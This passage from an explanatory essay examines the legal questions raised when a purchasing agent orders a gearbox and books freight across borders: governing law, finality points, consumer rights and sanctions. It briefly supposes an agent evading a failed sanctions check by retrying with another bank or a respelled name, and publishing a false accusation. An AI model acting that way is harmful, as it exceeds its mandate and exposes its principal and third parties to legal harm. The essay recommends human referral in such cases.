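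The simplest approach is to name the governing rules in advance. BIS recommends that a platform's documents specify a governing law for every provision, though not necessarily the same law for all of them. The factory and the supplier could agree that Japanese law governs their contract, while Virginia law governs the factory's contract with the tool's provider.

This works as long as the two contracts deal with different questions. Suppose the supplier allows cancellation until 9:00 on Wednesday, but the tool's terms make every order final on submission. If the factory can reach the supplier only through the tool, it may be unable to use its right to cancel. The parties need to agree which terms take priority and which time zone applies to deadlines. In winter, 9:00 in Japan is 1:00 in Germany, so an agent that reads the deadline as German time will place it eight hours too late.

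The factory could also list acceptable governing laws in the agent's mandate, next to the spending limit. The agent could then accept German or Japanese law without asking, but would have to ask before accepting any other. This takes little effort and seems worth doing for any large order. But a contract usually binds only the parties to it. If the supplier goes bankrupt, its liquidator may have powers under Japanese law that the contract cannot remove.

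### All three bookings or none

The factory also needs a freight firm to ship the gearbox and a customs broker to clear it, and again it wants all three arrangements or none.

Part of Project Agorá's method would work here without a shared platform. Before releasing anything, the agent's software could ask the supplier to confirm that it may export the gearbox, the freight firm to confirm that it will carry it, and the factory's bank to confirm that it sees no obstacle to paying. Project Agorá's payments settle within seconds of the money being locked, but a gearbox may take weeks to build, and the confirmations might not stay valid that long because export rules can change. The software would need to repeat the most important checks before shipment and payment.

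The agent also needs instructions about what to do after a refusal. It might treat a failed sanctions check as an ordinary error and try another bank or resubmit the name with a different spelling, which a bank could see as an attempt to evade sanctions. Some of Project Agorá's participants thought that even a "fail" with no explanation might indicate that a bank was considering a report of suspicious activity, which the bank may not be allowed to disclose. After a failed sanctions check, the agent should stop and refer the matter to a person.

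Locking is harder to copy. Each firm would have to make a binding promise, as in two-phase commit, but here the promise would also have to survive the firm's bankruptcy. If the freight firm fails and its liquidator can drop the booking, the factory still owes the supplier for the gearbox, even though the software made all three bookings take effect together.

### The latest of several finality points

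A more cautious method is to treat the whole arrangement as final only when its last part is. Suppose these deadlines apply, all in German time:

| Action | Final at |
|---|---|
| Freight booking | Monday, 15:00 |
| Gearbox order | Wednesday, 1:00 |
| Payment to the supplier | Thursday, 10:00 |

If *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the three finality points, then:

everything is final from max(t₁, t₂, t₃)

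everything can still be cancelled as of right before min(t₁, t₂, t₃)

The earliest point is Monday at 15:00, and the latest is Thursday at 10:00. Another of the factory's agents could wait until the latest point before relying on the purchase, for instance before scheduling the installation. This would delay the factory, but no other firm has to agree to it, because the factory is only choosing when to act.

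The latest point cannot serve as a deadline for cancelling. Although a payment to someone else was still pending, the freight firm had not agreed to hold space on a ship for free until Thursday. If the factory cancels on Tuesday, it can get out of the gearbox order but still owes for the freight.

The 67 hours between the two points resemble the hours between the mark and dollar payments in 1974. CLS and Project Agorá link the payments, which is better than waiting for such a gap to pass. The factory's agent could at least shorten the gap. It should book freight on Wednesday if the freight firm would accept the booking then, since freight is of no use until the gearbox order is firm.

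### No operator and no location

In finance, it is usually clear whose rules apply because a system has an operator with a rulebook. Under the EU's proposed regulation, even a network of computers with no central owner would need rules that make one company legally accountable, responsible and liable for the system. If a consortium ran the system, all its members would be jointly liable. ISDA considers it unrealistic to expect a company to accept unlimited liability of this kind.

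When an agent combines tools from several countries, nobody is in that position. The supplier, the freight firm and the tool's provider may not know about one another. If the order goes wrong, each can correctly say that it followed its own terms.

Without an operator, location is a poor way to decide which law applies. Article 9 works because someone can find out where a register is. The purchasing tool, however, may store copies of an order in several countries, and its provider can move them without telling anyone. The proposal's fallback is the law governing the system, which doesn't help here because no system is involved.

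The jurisdictions in Project Agorá also differ on how to locate an ownership dispute when no choice of law binds the third parties involved. At least one uses the place most closely connected with the relationship, often where the participant in the dispute is incorporated. Others consider who has control or possession, and where. For the agent's order, control could be located in Germany, where the factory directs the agent, in Virginia, where the provider runs the server, or in Japan, where the supplier keeps its records.

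One solution is to apply the law of the place where the tool's provider has its registered office, which anyone can look up. The EU's proposal does this for accounts used for collateral. ISDA objects that if a French bank holds an account at its German branch, French law might govern the collateral while German law governs other questions of ownership. That is a serious problem for a bank with billions in collateral. For a $40,000 gearbox, knowing which law applies may matter more than finding the most suitable one, although providers could choose their registered offices to get the law they prefer.

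Using an operator that already exists may be more practical. A German buyer's bank and a Japanese merchant's bank can belong to the same card network, and its dispute rules apply to them because they agreed to those rules when they joined. A marketplace could set dispute rules for buyers and suppliers in the same way. An agent that buys from abroad through such an operator has fewer sellers to choose from, but its principal knows in advance where to complain.

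None of this helps when an action affects someone who hasn't agreed to any contract. If the agent publishes a false accusation on an American website about an engineer in Japan, a contract between the factory and the website can't stop the engineer from suing under whatever law a court decides applies.

### Laws that the parties cannot choose

All seven of Project Agorá's jurisdictions generally let the parties to a contract choose its governing law, but they also have mandatory laws that override that choice, including laws on bankruptcy, depositor protection and personal data. The project leaves those laws in force and attaches the trigger to whichever moment each country's insolvency law already protects.

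Consumer law is harder to accommodate. Suppose Anna lives in France and her agent buys a laptop charger from a shop in Japan. Under the shop's terms, Japanese law applies and every sale is final on dispatch. EU consumers can normally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. If the shop directs its business at France, the clause choosing Japanese law cannot take that right away from Anna.

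A shop that advertises in French and quotes prices in euros is probably looking for customers in France. But an agent can search the whole web and may choose a shop that has never looked for customers there. Anna might then lose a protection she takes for granted when she shops for herself. An agent could warn her before it buys.

If the right of withdrawal applies, the shop cannot safely rely on the sale when it dispatches the goods. If the seller fails to tell consumers about the right, they may be able to withdraw for up to 12 more months. The latest finality point could then be over a year after delivery, which is too late to be very useful for deciding when to rely on the sale.

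Sanctions can block the remedy as well as the original action. Suppose the gearbox order became irrevocable on Wednesday. On Friday, before the factory has paid, the EU freezes the assets of the supplier's new owner, and the freeze also covers the supplier. The contract may still be valid in Japan, but the factory's bank may be barred from paying. If the factory had already paid, a refund might not reach it without a government's permission, because an EU bank that handled the supplier's money would have to freeze it.

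Today, a bank in the middle of a payment chain may discover that the money belongs to a sanctioned person and have to freeze it. On Project Agorá's prototype, that bank checks the payment before it receives any money. If it reports a fail, the payment ends and the money stays where it was, which may leave it within the sanctioned person's reach. BIS notes that the duty to freeze funds may need further consideration.

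The order's five states, from proposed to compensated, don't allow for this. Software that handles cross-border orders would need a sixth, in which neither the agent nor its principal can release, cancel or refund anything until the responsible authority permits it.
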